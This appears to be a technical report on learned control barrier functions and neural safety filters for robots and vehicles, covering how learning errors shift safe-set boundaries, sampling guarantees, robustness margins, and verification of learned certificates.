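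The gauge network's plans had an average cost 0.7 per cent above the optimum, compared with 1.0 per cent for the projection network, and took 1.5 milliseconds to compute, compared with 24. Tabas and Zhang left the penalty network out of this comparison because the cost does not include violations, and they did not report how often it violated the constraints. The gauge and projection networks are built so that they never violate the constraints, provided the model is linear and disturbances stay within the assumed bounds. Their learning errors therefore only raise the cost, whereas learning errors can also cause violations when a constraint is folded into the cost.

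Projection can make training harder because all raw outputs that project to the same boundary point have the same effect, so the network gets no signal to distinguish them. Tabas and Zhang also suspect that projection favours plans on the boundary even when the best plan lies inside it.

Designers can combine a penalty with a filter. In *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation*, De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues (2026) trained a network to imitate a slow predictive controller that swings up a pendulum mounted on a rotating arm. They first added a logarithmic barrier to the training loss to keep the raw output within safe bounds. The barrier was zero outside the bounds, so an output that had crossed one received no gradient to bring it back, and training became unstable. Adding a quadratic penalty outside the bounds mitigated this.

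The guarantee comes from a safety filter in the last layer, not from either term. The filter projects the raw output onto the inputs that keep the next state in a control-invariant set, a set in which some admissible input can always keep the system. The penalty now serves only to keep the raw output close to values the filter will not have to change. The network reached the target from 95.7 per cent of 1,000 random starting states, compared with 95.8 per cent for the original controller, and the highest reliable control frequency rose from 1.4 to about 1,000 updates per second.

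Polevoy, Capalongo and colleagues (2026), in *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments*, divide the work in a similar way for a small aeroplane that avoids obstacles with a depth camera. A value function from reinforcement learning guides the aeroplane towards its goal beyond the planning horizon. Collision avoidance is a hard constraint in the planner, which bounds the probability of a collision over the horizon at a stated confidence. The aeroplane may take a poor route if the value function is wrong, but the collision bound does not depend on the value function.

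With a filter, the difficulty shifts to finding the set to enforce. De Baecke and colleagues would ideally use the largest control-invariant set, but it is often too hard to compute, so they suggest a control barrier function as a more conservative substitute. If a network has to learn that function, an error at the boundary of its safe set can make the filter let through an input that leads to a violation.

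## How errors in a learned control barrier function move the safe set

A safety filter that uses a learned CBF h̃ protects the system only as far as h̃ agrees with a true CBF h. Errors in the value of h̃ put the edge of the safe set in the wrong place, and errors in its slope make the filter miscalculate whether a movement leads towards that edge.

### Training on labelled states

Training a neural CBF takes sample states labelled safe or unsafe and, for some of the safe ones, an input that a safe controller chose there. In 2020, Robey, Hu and colleagues, in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, set these conditions for the network:

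- h̃(x) ≥ m_safe at each safe sample;
- h̃(x) ≤ −m_unsafe at each unsafe sample;
- ⟨∇h̃(x), F(x, u)⟩ + α(h̃(x)) ≥ m_deriv at each sample with an expert's input u.

The last line is the CBF inequality, and the constants m are positive margins. Ordinary training cannot easily enforce these conditions, so the loss adds up the amounts by which samples violate them. For example, a safe sample contributes max(0, m_safe − h̃(x)), which is zero once the sample meets its condition.

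These terms are still the core of the usual loss. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) adds several more, including one that lowers h̃ at states that random inputs would lead to. The paper adds this term because a filter changes the controller's inputs, so the system visits states that are missing from the training data, where h̃ is least reliable.

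A loss of zero proves that every sample meets its condition, but states between the samples may still violate theirs. Suppose safe samples are 0.1 apart, m_safe is 0.1 and the network's Lipschitz constant is 10. Halfway between two samples, h̃ can be as low as 0.1 − 10 × 0.05 = −0.4. Likewise, h̃ can be positive at an unsafe state between two unsafe samples. A small nonzero loss proves even less, because an average shortfall of 0.001 over 10,000 samples may come from a single sample that misses its condition by 10.

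The labels may also leave the edge of the learned safe set undetermined. In a navigation task, Tabbara and Sibai label states inside an obstacle as unsafe and states at least 3 units away from it as safe, but leave the band between unlabeled. The labels therefore don't determine where in this band h̃ crosses zero.

Labels can also be wrong. If "safe" only means "outside the obstacle", a car that can no longer stop before the wall is labelled safe. To avoid this, in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) simulate a set of emergency manoeuvres from each state, within the steering and motor limits, and label the state safe only if at least one manoeuvre avoids a collision. A safe state may be labelled unsafe if the set lacks a manoeuvre that would have worked. But the simulation uses a learned model of the vehicle, and errors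 in that model can also cause an unsafe state to be labelled safe.

### A value error moves the edge

Suppose the learned barrier function h̃ differs from the true function h by at most ε. Just outside the true edge of the safe set, h falls by about ‖∇h‖ per unit of distance, so it reaches −ε at a distance of about ε/‖∇h‖. The learned value can still be zero there, so the learned edge can be that far out. With ε = 0.01, the edge can move by up to about 0.01 if the slope is 1, and up to about 0.1 if the slope is 0.1. If the slope is zero at the edge, as for h(x) = −x³, the same error can move it by about 0.2.

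A network that imitates a logarithmic barrier fails near the edge because the barrier becomes too steep, but errors in a learned CBF do harm where h is too flat. Only the ratio of the error to the slope of h matters, so multiplying h by 10 does not help if the network's error also grows tenfold. The ratio depends on direction. For the braking car, h = d − v²/(2a) changes by 1 per metre of distance and, at 10 m/s with a = 5 m/s², by 2 per m/s of speed. An error of 0.5 in h therefore corresponds to 0.5 m of distance or 0.25 m/s of speed.

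One remedy is to train the network towards a known slope. In *Learning Barrier Functions with Memory for Robust Safe Navigation*, Long, Qian and colleagues (2020) trained networks on laser scans to output the signed distance to an obstacle, which is positive outside the obstacle and negative inside. The gradient of this distance has length 1, so they added a loss term that pushes the network's gradient towards that length. When the gradient is close to that length, an error of one centimetre in the network's output moves the edge by about one centimetre. On the surfaces of eight simulated objects, the average error was 1.8 cm. It was 5.7 cm for networks trained only on the latest scan, because their estimates got worse on the sides of the object that the robot had already passed.

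A filter can allow for a value error of up to ε by using h̃ − ε in place of h̃. Wherever h̃ − ε ≥ 0, the true h is also non-negative. In the worst case, h̃ was already too low by ε, and the new edge lies 2ε/‖∇h‖ inside the true one. With ε = 0.01 and ‖∇h‖ = 0.1, the filter excludes a strip of safe states 0.2 wide.

### A slope error misjudges the motion

If the filter satisfied the CBF inequality for h̃ − ε at every instant, h̃ − ε would never become negative, so the margin ε would be enough. A slope error matters because it can leave the filter with no input that satisfies the inequality, or make it accept a dangerous input that the system then holds for too long.

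For example, a drone flies along a straight wall at a fixed 10 m/s and can move sideways at up to 0.5 m/s. Let x be its position along the wall and y its distance from it, in metres. The true function is h = y, and the network has learned

h̃ = y + 0.001·sin(100x).

The learned value of h is never wrong by more than a millimetre, but its slope along the wall is wrong by up to 0.1. The forward speed multiplies this slope error, so the apparent rate of change of h can be wrong by up to 1 m/s.

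At x = 0 the learned edge and the true edge coincide, but the filter still allows the drone to move sideways towards the wall at the full 0.5 m/s, because the forward motion seems to raise h̃ at 1 m/s. If the controller updates its input every 50 milliseconds, the drone can get 2.5 cm closer to the wall before the next correction, which is 25 times the largest value error. At x = 0.031 the slope error has the opposite sign, so at the edge the filter requires the drone to retreat at 1 m/s, which it cannot do.

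This can happen when the learned edge is nearly in the right place but tilted relative to the true edge. If the two edges coincided everywhere, the learned gradient would be perpendicular to the true edge, and an error in its length alone would not change whether a movement leads into or out of the safe set.

One can calculate how much room the true function must leave for such errors. Let δ be the largest slope error, let α(h) = γh, and suppose that at every state some admissible input satisfies the true inequality with a surplus m:

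⟨∇h, F⟩ ≥ −γh + m.

Replacing ∇h with ∇h̃ lowers the left-hand side by at most δ‖F‖. The filter uses h̃ − ε, which can be as low as h − 2ε, and this raises its demand by at most 2γε. The same input therefore still passes the filter if

m ≥ δ‖F‖ + 2γε.

For the drone, δ‖F‖ is about 1 m/s, while 2γε is 0.002 m/s for γ = 1 per second. The drone's surplus at the edge is at most 0.5 m/s, so to cover these errors, either its speed or the network's slope error would have to be halved. Some definitions of a CBF require a strict inequality, and hence a positive surplus. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) does so to keep the controller Lipschitz continuous, but doesn't specify how large the surplus should be.

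Long and colleagues put the slope error into the filter itself. Their controller may only use inputs for which

⟨∇h̃, F⟩ − δ(x)‖F‖ + α(h̃ − ε(x)) ≥ 0,

where the error bounds ε and δ may vary with the state x. Any such input satisfies the exact inequality for h, whatever the errors are within their bounds. Because ‖F‖ depends on the input, the constraint is no longer linear, but the problem remains convex and quick to solve.

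In simulations with a wheeled robot, this controller reached its goal in all eight environments. A controller that treated h̃ as exact failed in three, with collisions. Where both succeeded, the first controller strayed an average of 0.42 metres from the planned path, compared with 0.36 metres for the second.

The theorem behind the method assumes that both errors have known bounds and vanish at the edge. The experiment met neither assumption. The error averaged 1.8 cm on the objects' surfaces, which are the edge, and Long and colleagues based their bounds on such averages. They leave computing real bounds to future work. The simulations are therefore evidence that the margin helps, but not that the guarantee held.

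### From samples to a whole region

The conditions on samples give a guarantee for a whole region if the samples are dense enough and the functions change slowly enough between them. Suppose h̃ has Lipschitz constant L_h and is at most −m_unsafe at every unsafe sample, and every unsafe state lies within a distance r of one of these samples. Then h̃ can rise by at most L_h·r between the sample and the state, so it is negative at every unsafe state if r < m_unsafe/L_h.

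Robey and colleagues apply this argument to all three conditions. The spacing must be at most m_safe/L_h for safe states and at most m_deriv/L_q for the CBF inequality, where L_q is the Lipschitz constant of q(x) = ⟨∇h̃, F⟩ + α(h̃) with the expert's input held fixed. If all three hold, h̃ is a valid CBF on the sampled region. They also sample a layer around this region and treat it as unsafe, whether it is or not, so that the learned safe set cannot extend beyond the data.

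Larger margins allow sparser samples, but they require h̃ to fall further between safe and unsafe states. With m_safe = 0.1, m_unsafe = 0.3 and L_h = 6, the fall from 0.1 to −0.3 needs a distance of at least 0.067. Robey and colleagues therefore drop the m_safe condition for safe samples closer than this to an unsafe one. The learned safe set may then exclude some of the safe states within that distance.

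The condition on q is usually the hardest to meet. Since q contains the gradient of h̃, its Lipschitz constant L_q includes a term equal to the curvature of h̃ times the system's speed. If both are 10, this term alone adds 100 to L_q, and a margin of 0.05 then requires a spacing of at most 0.0005.

In an example with two state variables, Robey and colleagues checked all the conditions, using a spacing of 0.0167 for the safe samples and 0.033 for the unsafe ones. Their learned function was a weighted sum of 200 random cosine waves rather than a neural network. They used the steepness at each sample as its local Lipschitz constant, but the proof requires an upper bound over the sample's whole neighbourhood.

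The number of samples at spacing r grows like (R/r)^n for a region of diameter R with n state variables. At a spacing of 0.0167, a region of diameter 1 takes about 3,600 samples with two variables, 13 million with four and 47 billion with six. Robey and colleagues also trained a neural CBF for two aircraft, a system with six variables, and tested it only in simulation, where the aircraft avoided each other from every starting position tried.

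The Lipschitz constants of neural networks are also hard to compute. Computing L_h exactly is NP-hard, and the simple upper bound, the product of the norms of the weight matrices, is far too high. Better bounds on L_h existed in 2020, but Robey and colleagues knew of no general way to estimate the Lipschitz constant of a network's gradient except by sampling after training.

Expert demonstrations reduce the number of samples needed because only the states near them have to be sampled. Demonstrations that also show how to move away from danger make q larger without making h̃ steeper. But the guarantee covers only the sampled region, and Tabbara and Sibai point out that proofs of this type assume the data cover every state the system will visit.

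### Bounding the violation instead of excluding it

A system that is safe without disturbances can become unsafe under an arbitrarily small one. For example, if ẋ = 0, the state never moves, so every set is invariant, but a constant drift of any size eventually carries the state out. *Sufficient Conditions for Robust Safety in Differential Inclusions Using Barrier Functions* (2022) calls a system robustly safe only if it tolerates disturbances up to a strictly positive, possibly state-dependent, margin.

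A CBF often limits the damage when a disturbance is too large to exclude all violations. Suppose a disturbance lowers the rate of change of h by at most w, so that the system satisfies only

ḣ ≥ −γh − w.

At h = −w/γ the right-hand side is zero, so h cannot fall below this value. The original safe set is no longer invariant, but the slightly larger set h ≥ −w/γ is. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, call this property input-to-state safety, meaning that the enlargement depends on the size of the disturbance and disappears when the disturbance does.

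Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, applied the same idea to a car that had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind another. Their controller had no information about the slope of the road, which could alter the rate of change of h by up to 1.77 m/s. With γ = 5 per second, the distance between the cars could therefore fall short of the required gap by at most 0.353 metres. In a simulation, the shortfall came within a millimetre of this bound. A larger γ lowers the bound but requires harder braking.

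Not every safe controller has this property. Kolathaya and Ames consider the system ẋ = −x + x²u, which must stay at x ≤ 2. It does so with u = 0, but if a disturbance adds 1 to the input, a state starting at x = 2 goes to infinity within 0.7 units of time. The controller u = −x², which pushes back hardest where the input has the most influence, keeps x below 2.25 under the same disturbance.

Input-to-state safety can treat a learned network's error as the disturbance. This applies most directly when the network imitates a safe controller, because its error is then an error in the control input. *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (2025) takes this approach and concludes that the resulting system is close to safe, but not exactly safe.

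He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, extend the idea to errors in the certificate itself and call the result error-to-state safety. Their system moves in discrete time steps. In this report's sign convention, the CBF condition is

h(next state) ≥ β·h(current state), with 0 ≤ β < 1.

β is the fraction of h that must remain after each step. With β = 0.9, h may fall by at most a tenth per step inside the safe set, and any violation outside it must shrink by at least a tenth per step.

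The network learns a score P(x, u) for each pair of state and input, so the filter needs no model of the dynamics. For an exact score, some admissible input always has P(x, u) ≥ h(x), and every input leads to h(next state) ≥ β·P(x, u). The filter would then accept all inputs with P ≥ 0. If the learned score can be wrong by ε, one can find the necessary changes as follows:

1. Suppose the current state satisfies h ≥ −c for some c ≥ 0. Some input then has a true score of at least −c, but its learned score may be as low as −(c + ε). The filter has to accept scores down to this value, or it may find no input at all.
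2. An input with this learned score may have a true score of only −(c + 2ε). The next state is then guaranteed only h ≥ −β(c + 2ε).
3. The state stays in the set h ≥ −c if β(c + 2ε) ≤ c. The smallest such c is 2βε/(1 − β).

The filter's threshold is therefore lower by c + ε, which equals ε(1 + β)/(1 − β). At β = 0.9, the threshold is 19ε lower and the safe set grows by 18ε. To keep the enlarged set within the real constraint, the designer has to tighten the constraint by 18ε before constructing h.

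This calculation assumes a valid CBF is available to generate the training scores. If the network learns from an expert controller instead, h is also learned, and the tightening becomes 2ε/(1 − β).

| β | Relaxation of the filter | Tightening, known CBF | Tightening, learned from an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2ε | 0.2ε | 2.2ε |
| 0.5 | 3ε | 2ε | 4ε |
| 0.9 | 19ε | 18ε | 20ε |
| 0.99 | 199ε | 198ε | 200ε |

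The factors are large for β near 1 because each step can add a new error while removing only a small part of the existing violation. Faster updates increase the factors further if ε stays the same. A controller that updates twice as often needs a β of about 0.95 instead of 0.9 to approach the edge at the same rate, so the relaxation rises from 19ε to 39ε.

In a simulation of a vehicle among obstacles, He and colleagues learned from an expert with β = 0.1. The inequalities held with ε = 0.083 at all training samples. This ε requires a tightening of 0.184, and the researchers used 0.2. The speed had to stay between 0 and 1, so the tightened limits were 0.2 and 0.8. With the same ε and β = 0.9, the tightening would be 1.66, and no speed would satisfy the limits. Extending ε from the samples to all states requires a further statistical argument.

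The analysis does not cover certificates that reinforcement learning produces from the safety value function. For these certificates, β is 1, which makes the factor infinite, and the learning error may grow without bound.

### Why finite certificates replaced infinite ones

The CBFs discussed so far are zeroing CBFs, which are zero at the edge of the safe set. A reciprocal CBF goes to infinity there. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) give two examples modelled on barriers from optimisation, B = 1/h and B = −ln(h/(1 + h)). Earlier work required that B never increase, so the state could never move closer to the edge, even from far inside the set. Ames and colleagues relaxed this condition to Ḃ ≤ γ/B. For B = 1/h, this means ḣ ≥ −γh³, so the state may approach the edge but must slow down as it does.

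With an exact model and sufficiently strong inputs, zeroing and reciprocal CBFs both keep the state inside the safe set. They differ once an error makes the inequality impossible to satisfy. A zeroing CBF can still bring the state back after it crosses the edge because, as Xu and colleagues put it, there are "two sides of zero" but only one side of infinity. With a reciprocal CBF, the state can reach the edge only if the required input becomes unbounded, which no real motor can supply. *Scaling-Based Reciprocal Control Barrier Functions for Nonholonomic Mobile Robots* (2026), which still uses the reciprocal form, acknowledges that its function is undefined on the edge and that the required input may become large nearby.

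Errors in h also do more harm in reciprocal form. If h is 0.002 and the estimate can be off by 0.001, the estimate of 1/h can be anywhere between 333 and 1,000. An error larger than 0.002 can give 1/h the wrong sign. A network that learns 1/h directly is also constrained by the Lipschitz limit. A zeroing CBF has moderate values and slopes on both sides of the edge, so a network can learn it from both safe and unsafe samples.

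The reciprocal form has an advantage when the size of the disturbances is unknown. *Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function* (2025) studies the equation ż = −αz + β/z, where z > 0 plays the role of h and α and β are positive constants. The term β/z pushes z away from zero, more strongly as z gets closer. Against a constant disturbance w that pulls towards zero, z settles near β/w if β is small. The same balance held the minimiser at a gap of μ/g in the wall problem. For β = 0.01 and w = 1, z stops at about 0.01, and the designer does not need to know w. The input must still be strong enough to match the disturbance, and if h is learned, the method protects the learned boundary rather than the true one.

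### Input limits and time steps

A learned inequality is useful only if the system has an input that satisfies it. When inputs are limited, even a correctly placed obstacle boundary can produce an inequality that no available input satisfies, such as when a car is already too close to stop. Methods that compensate for errors with a larger γ or an additional push need even stronger inputs. *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints* (2026) therefore extends input-to-state safety to systems with limited inputs.

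Vamsi and colleagues treat the steering and motor limits as fixed and relax the learned barrier inequality when the two conflict. Their filter therefore always finds an input within these limits, but it no longer guarantees safety at states where the inequality was relaxed. On a simulated racing car, an ordinary planner had unsafe episodes on 12 of 200 new track layouts without the filter and on none with it. The true failure rate with the filter could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

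They also prove a bound on how much the filter's input can differ from the one that exact models would give. The bound depends on how strongly the input affects the barrier. For the braking car, each additional m/s² of braking raises ḣ by v/a, which is 2 at a speed of 10 m/s but only 0.1 at 0.5 m/s. An error of 0.1 m/s in the learned ḣ therefore changes the required braking by 0.05 m/s² at the higher speed and by 1 m/s² at the lower one.

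Time steps cause errors even if h is exact, because the controller holds each input until its next update. Suppose the car drives at 10 m/s, updates every 0.05 seconds and uses γ = 40 per second. At h = 0.25 metres, the CBF inequality requires no braking. During the next step the car covers half a metre, so h drops to −0.25 metres. The filter satisfied the inequality at the update, but the car can no longer stop in time and hits the wall at about 1.6 m/s.

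The discrete-time condition avoids this by testing the state after the step. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) notes that this condition limits the fraction of the safety margin that a single step can use up. For the continuous condition, a common-sense rule is to keep γ below 1/Δt, where Δt is the time between updates. Under this rule, raising γ cannot reduce the violation w/γ below w·Δt. For the car on the unknown slope, with w = 1.77 m/s and an update every 0.05 seconds, that limit is about 9 centimetres.

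## Failures found when learned certificates are checked

The formulas for displaced edges and misjudged motion give the effects of errors in a learned certificate. To find out whether trained networks contain such errors, researchers run a program that searches for a counterexample, a state that violates one of the certificate's conditions. A single counterexample makes the certificate false. If the program proves that none exists, the certificate is valid for the model of the system. Many programs use rough bounds on the network's output, so they can also stop without an answer. When that happens, they reject the certificate even though it may be valid.

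A system with a false certificate can still avoid a crash. It may never visit the states where the certificate is wrong, or it may leave the certified set without hitting an obstacle.

### A certificate that failed with zero tolerance

In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) trained two networks together, one to steer a car along a straight path and one to certify that a car starting within 1 unit of the path stays within 5. The car drives at a constant speed of 1, and its state is its distance from the path and its angle to it. The controller has 5 hidden neurons and the certificate has 10, with a smooth variant of ReLU. The certificate B is negative inside the certified set, so B has to be falling wherever B = 0.

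Zhao and colleagues trained on samples from a grid of 256 × 256 states. Hardly any grid point lies exactly on the zero level set of the barrier function B, so they applied the loss's derivative condition to all samples where B was between −0.01 and 0.01. They first required only that the derivative of B not be positive, and the resulting certificate failed formal verification. They then required the derivative to be at most −0.01 and trained the networks further, and the new certificate passed.

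The first certificate may have been false between the samples, or it may have been valid but failed the check because the checker was too coarse. The grid points are about 0.047 apart in the distance direction. If B changes by 1 per unit of distance, the band that the loss tested is only 0.02 wide, so more than half of the grid lines in that direction cross it without a sample inside. The checker replaced the activation function and its derivative with straight pieces plus error bounds, and Zhao and colleagues write that larger tolerances compensate for the errors this causes. They do not report a counterexample or where the check failed.

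A larger tolerance does not always help. The derivative of B is the product of the gradient's length, the system's speed and the cosine of the angle between gradient and velocity. With a gradient of length 1, a speed of 100 and an angle of 90.5 degrees, the derivative is −0.87, far below the required −0.01. But if the checker can compute the gradient's direction only to within 1 degree, it cannot rule out a derivative as high as +0.87, and the certificate fails. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a loss term that pushes the angle away from 90 degrees.

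### Seven false certificates for safe systems

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its zero level set consists of flat pieces. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) use this to build an exact test in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*. They prove that the certified set is forward invariant if and only if the system's velocity points into the set or along its edge on every flat piece. Their method can therefore both confirm and refute a certificate, which to their knowledge no earlier method for ReLU certificates could do.

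Of 24 certificates tested on four systems without a control input, 17 were valid and seven were false. The certificates had 16 to 192 hidden neurons. The start set was a ball of radius 0.2 around the origin, and the unsafe set was a ball of radius 1 around the point where every variable equals 3.

| State variables | Certificates tested | False | Hidden neurons in the false ones | Linear regions on the boundary |
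|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 128; 96 + 96 | 188; 348 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 64 + 64 | 2,069 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 16 + 16; 24 + 24 | 2,699; 11,522 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 10 + 10; 12 + 12 | 3,052; 7,728 |

The equations of all four systems imply that they are safe, although the networks failed to prove it. Every variable is at least 2 in the unsafe set. In the systems with three, four and six variables, every variable stays within 0.2 of zero on any trajectory from the start set. In the two-variable system, such a trajectory stays within 1 of the origin.

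The clearest case is the six-variable system, which moves straight towards the origin from every state. A ball of radius 1 would therefore have been a valid certified set. Any counterexample must be a state from which a step towards the origin leaves the learned set, which means the set has a dent or a hole there.

The invariance test covers only the zero level set, so all seven counterexamples lie on it. Ren and colleagues do not report where on it the counterexamples lie, how close they are to a kink (where two flat pieces meet), or how large the violations are. Their theorem implies, however, that a violation is never confined to a kink. If the velocity points outwards across a flat piece at its edge, it also does so at nearby points within the piece, because the velocity changes continuously.

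Within each system, the false certificates tended to come from the larger networks, probably because each additional flat piece is another place where a violation can occur. However, the largest network for the three-variable system had 15,558 regions and passed. Ren and colleagues report only one network of each size, so the results do not give a failure rate for any size.

For comparison, Ren and colleagues checked the same 24 certificates with a 2023 method that can confirm certificates but not refute them. It confirmed five, all for the two-variable system, but only on the assumption that its solver had found the true optimum. It ran out of memory on six. It gave no verdict on the remaining 13, nine of which were valid, so discarding every certificate without a verdict would have rejected more valid certificates than false ones.

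The outcome can also depend on how tightly a method encloses the zero level set. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) builds the check into the training loss, so a certificate is valid once training converges. Over ten random initialisations per setting, the choice of enclosure made a large difference for two of the three network architectures and almost none for the other. Systems with more complex dynamics tended to need a more elaborate enclosure.

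### Certified sets that the inputs cannot hold

A certificate can also be false because it requires more control input than the motors can deliver. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) shows this first for a function derived by hand. A vehicle approaches a wall at speed v from distance d and can brake at no more than 1 m/s². The candidate function is h = αd − v, which permits speeds up to αd. According to the paper, it is valid only for α = 0, which forbids any movement towards the wall.

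The violations lie far from the wall. For α = 1 per second, the edge of the certified set is at v = d, and a vehicle there needs a deceleration numerically equal to v to stay inside. The brakes can provide this at 0.5 metres and 0.5 m/s. They are too weak at 1.5 metres and 1.5 m/s, so the certificate fails and the vehicle leaves the certified set, though it still stops in time, after 1.125 metres. At 8 metres and 8 m/s, it would need 32 metres to stop, so it hits the wall. Along the edge of the set, a collision is unavoidable only for states more than 2 metres from the wall.

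If failure is unavoidable from some of the states labelled safe, no function can satisfy all the terms of a neural CBF's loss. According to So and colleagues, the learned zero level set then lies outside the true one, and the network violates the derivative condition there. If the labels are too cautious, the certificate can be valid, but it covers only a small set of states.

So and colleagues avoid these labels by learning a different function. They simulate trajectories under a given control policy and train the network to predict the worst constraint violation that will occur if the system keeps following that policy. They prove that the exact function is a CBF for any policy. A filter based on it is at least as safe as the original policy, so they use the filtered controller as the next policy and repeat the training, at most three times.

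They compared this method with a hand-derived CBF, a predictive safety filter, two other ways of training neural CBFs and, where the dynamics allowed it, a polynomial method. All networks had three layers of 256 tanh neurons. The systems ranged from the vehicle with two state variables to a model of an F-16 fighter jet with 16, in which the ordinary controller steered the jet nose-first toward the ground. On the two-variable system, every method kept some region safe, but only theirs covered nearly all of the true safe set without interfering more than necessary. The differences were larger on a Segway and on the jet.

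In a task with two quadcopters, a moving obstacle and 12 state variables, the share of sampled starting states that were unsafe fell to near zero after two rounds, 90 per cent lower than with the next best method. Two real drones then avoided a walking robot while staying within radio range of each other.

All of this evidence comes from simulation and flight, and So and colleagues stress that they cannot claim any safety guarantee, or even that the learned function is a CBF, without verifying the derivative condition. They give two-dimensional plots of the regions where each filter keeps the system safe, but they did not search for counterexamples or measure how far the failures lie from the zero level set.

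### Learned boundaries beside a computed one

For systems with few state variables, researchers can compute the true safe set on a grid and compare the learned boundary with it. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a car that drives at a speed of 1 around a circular obstacle of radius 0.8. The state is two position coordinates and the heading, and the reference grid had 91 × 91 × 40 points. They compared three learned functions at 60,000 test states, half of them drawn from a ring around the obstacle.

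The paper's own method trains a series of classifiers. The first learns to identify states from which the car can stay safe for one step. Each later one learns to identify states from which the car can move safely into the set the previous one accepted, so the accepted set shrinks towards the states from which the car can stay safe indefinitely. The two other methods learn a value function whose sign is meant to separate safe from unsafe states. One uses the known dynamics, and the other uses the same recorded data as the classifiers. The table gives averages over three training runs. Overlap is the size of the intersection of the learned and true sets divided by the size of their union.

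| Method | Overlap with the reference | Unsafe states marked safe | Safe states marked unsafe | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series of classifiers | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| Value function, known dynamics | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |
| Value function, recorded data | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |

The method with the lowest overlap was the only one that never marked an unsafe state as safe. The classifiers' false-safe rate varied widely between training runs, with a mean of 0.42% and a standard deviation of 0.28 percentage points.

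Wang and Zhang attribute part of the difficulty to discounting, which multiplies the value by a factor below 1 for each step into the future. With a factor of 0.95, a violation of 0.1 that is 50 steps away contributes less than 0.008. A network error of 0.01 can then flip the sign. The classifiers avoid this because their targets are always 0 or 1, however many steps ahead they predict.

In a slice of the state space with fixed heading, the boundaries from the classifiers and from the value function with known dynamics follow the reference closely. Wang and Zhang do not report how far the misclassified states lie from the true boundary, so the 0.42 per cent could form a thin layer along it or a few larger patches.

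With more state variables, overall scores can hide a badly misplaced boundary. *Contract2Reach* (2026) describes a 40-dimensional test in which an existing method, MPC-DeepReach, had the best overlap and the lowest false-safe rate but misplaced the boundary entirely on some slices. These slices take up so little of the 40-dimensional space that the scores barely changed. For example, a fault that occurs only when each of ten variables lies in a particular tenth of its range affects one state in ten billion. Random testing will almost never find it, but a controller may steer straight into it. The method that *Contract2Reach* proposes placed a boundary on every slice, but it marked more unsafe states as safe overall.

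The boundary can also depend on training settings unrelated to the system. In the same benchmarks, the boundaries of the older methods varied considerably with the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. In the 40-dimensional test, a badly chosen learning rate made the new method miss part of the safe set but did not raise its false-safe rate.

Whether an error is dangerous or merely wasteful depends on its sign. *ConDR* (2026) explains this using the residual, the amount by which a learned value function fails to satisfy the equation that defines the exact one. A positive residual pushes the learned value too high, so the network marks unsafe states as safe. A negative residual only enlarges the set it marks as unsafe. Ordinary training favours neither sign. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local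 Windows*, point out that this is worse when a single network must cover many arrangements of obstacles, because rare arrangements can produce false-safe states. These states lie far from most of the training data, and an average over common arrangements will not reveal them. Both papers design their training so that the remaining error is on the cautious side.

### Unverified certificates that did well

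In *Learning Barrier Certificates*, Luo and Ma (2021) wanted a reinforcement learning algorithm that commits no violations even during training. They built four tasks with two to four state variables, and in three of them the best policy has to operate close to the edge of what is safe. In one, the reward is highest when a motor holds a pole at about 24 degrees, the largest angle at which the motor can still balance it. The constraint allows about 86 degrees, so a pole at rest at 40 degrees satisfies it, but the motor can no longer stop the pole from falling.

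Their algorithm starts from a policy that is safe but gets low reward. It builds two of the certificate's conditions into the network's formula, so that the starting state is always inside the certified set and the unsafe states are always outside. For invariance, it searches the certified set for states whose successors lie farthest outside and trains the certificate and the policy on them. It also learns the dynamics, and counts a state as certified only if several learned models all predict that its successor stays inside.

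Over four runs per task, the algorithm had no violations. Four other reinforcement learning methods produced at least 80 unsafe trajectories even on the simple pendulum, and hundreds on harder tasks. Luo and Ma did not count the unsafe trajectories in the 40,000 steps of earlier data that two of these methods also received. The other methods learn what is unsafe mainly by observing violations, so they could hardly have avoided them, and the results do not compare one certificate with another.

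Luo and Ma also replaced the learned certificate with a hand-designed function. That version earned low rewards and had many violations. They suspect that sometimes no available action would have kept the state inside the hand-designed set.

Luo and Ma did not formally verify their learned certificates. Their search for bad states may miss some, and they describe their estimate of the model error as heuristic. They report zero unsafe episodes but not whether or where the certificate's conditions failed, so the count describes the system's behavior and does not show whether the certificate was valid.

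Wang and Zhang's classifiers also did well when a controller used them to check its actions. On 17 benchmark tasks with simulated robots and cars, the controller met the cost limit every time and had the lowest average cost of seven methods. However, the limit was 10 units per episode, while the stated goal was zero. The average cost was zero, to the precision reported, on only five tasks, and it reached about 1.1 units on another. A fallback that picked the action with the lowest predicted cost also contributed to these results.

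*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports 286 failures in 100,000 simulated runs (0.29 per cent). All runs started from states that were safe by construction, so every failure was avoidable. A statistical test still certified the learned safe set over the whole region of interest, because the test allowed a failure rate of up to 1 per cent.

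### Negative values without a collision

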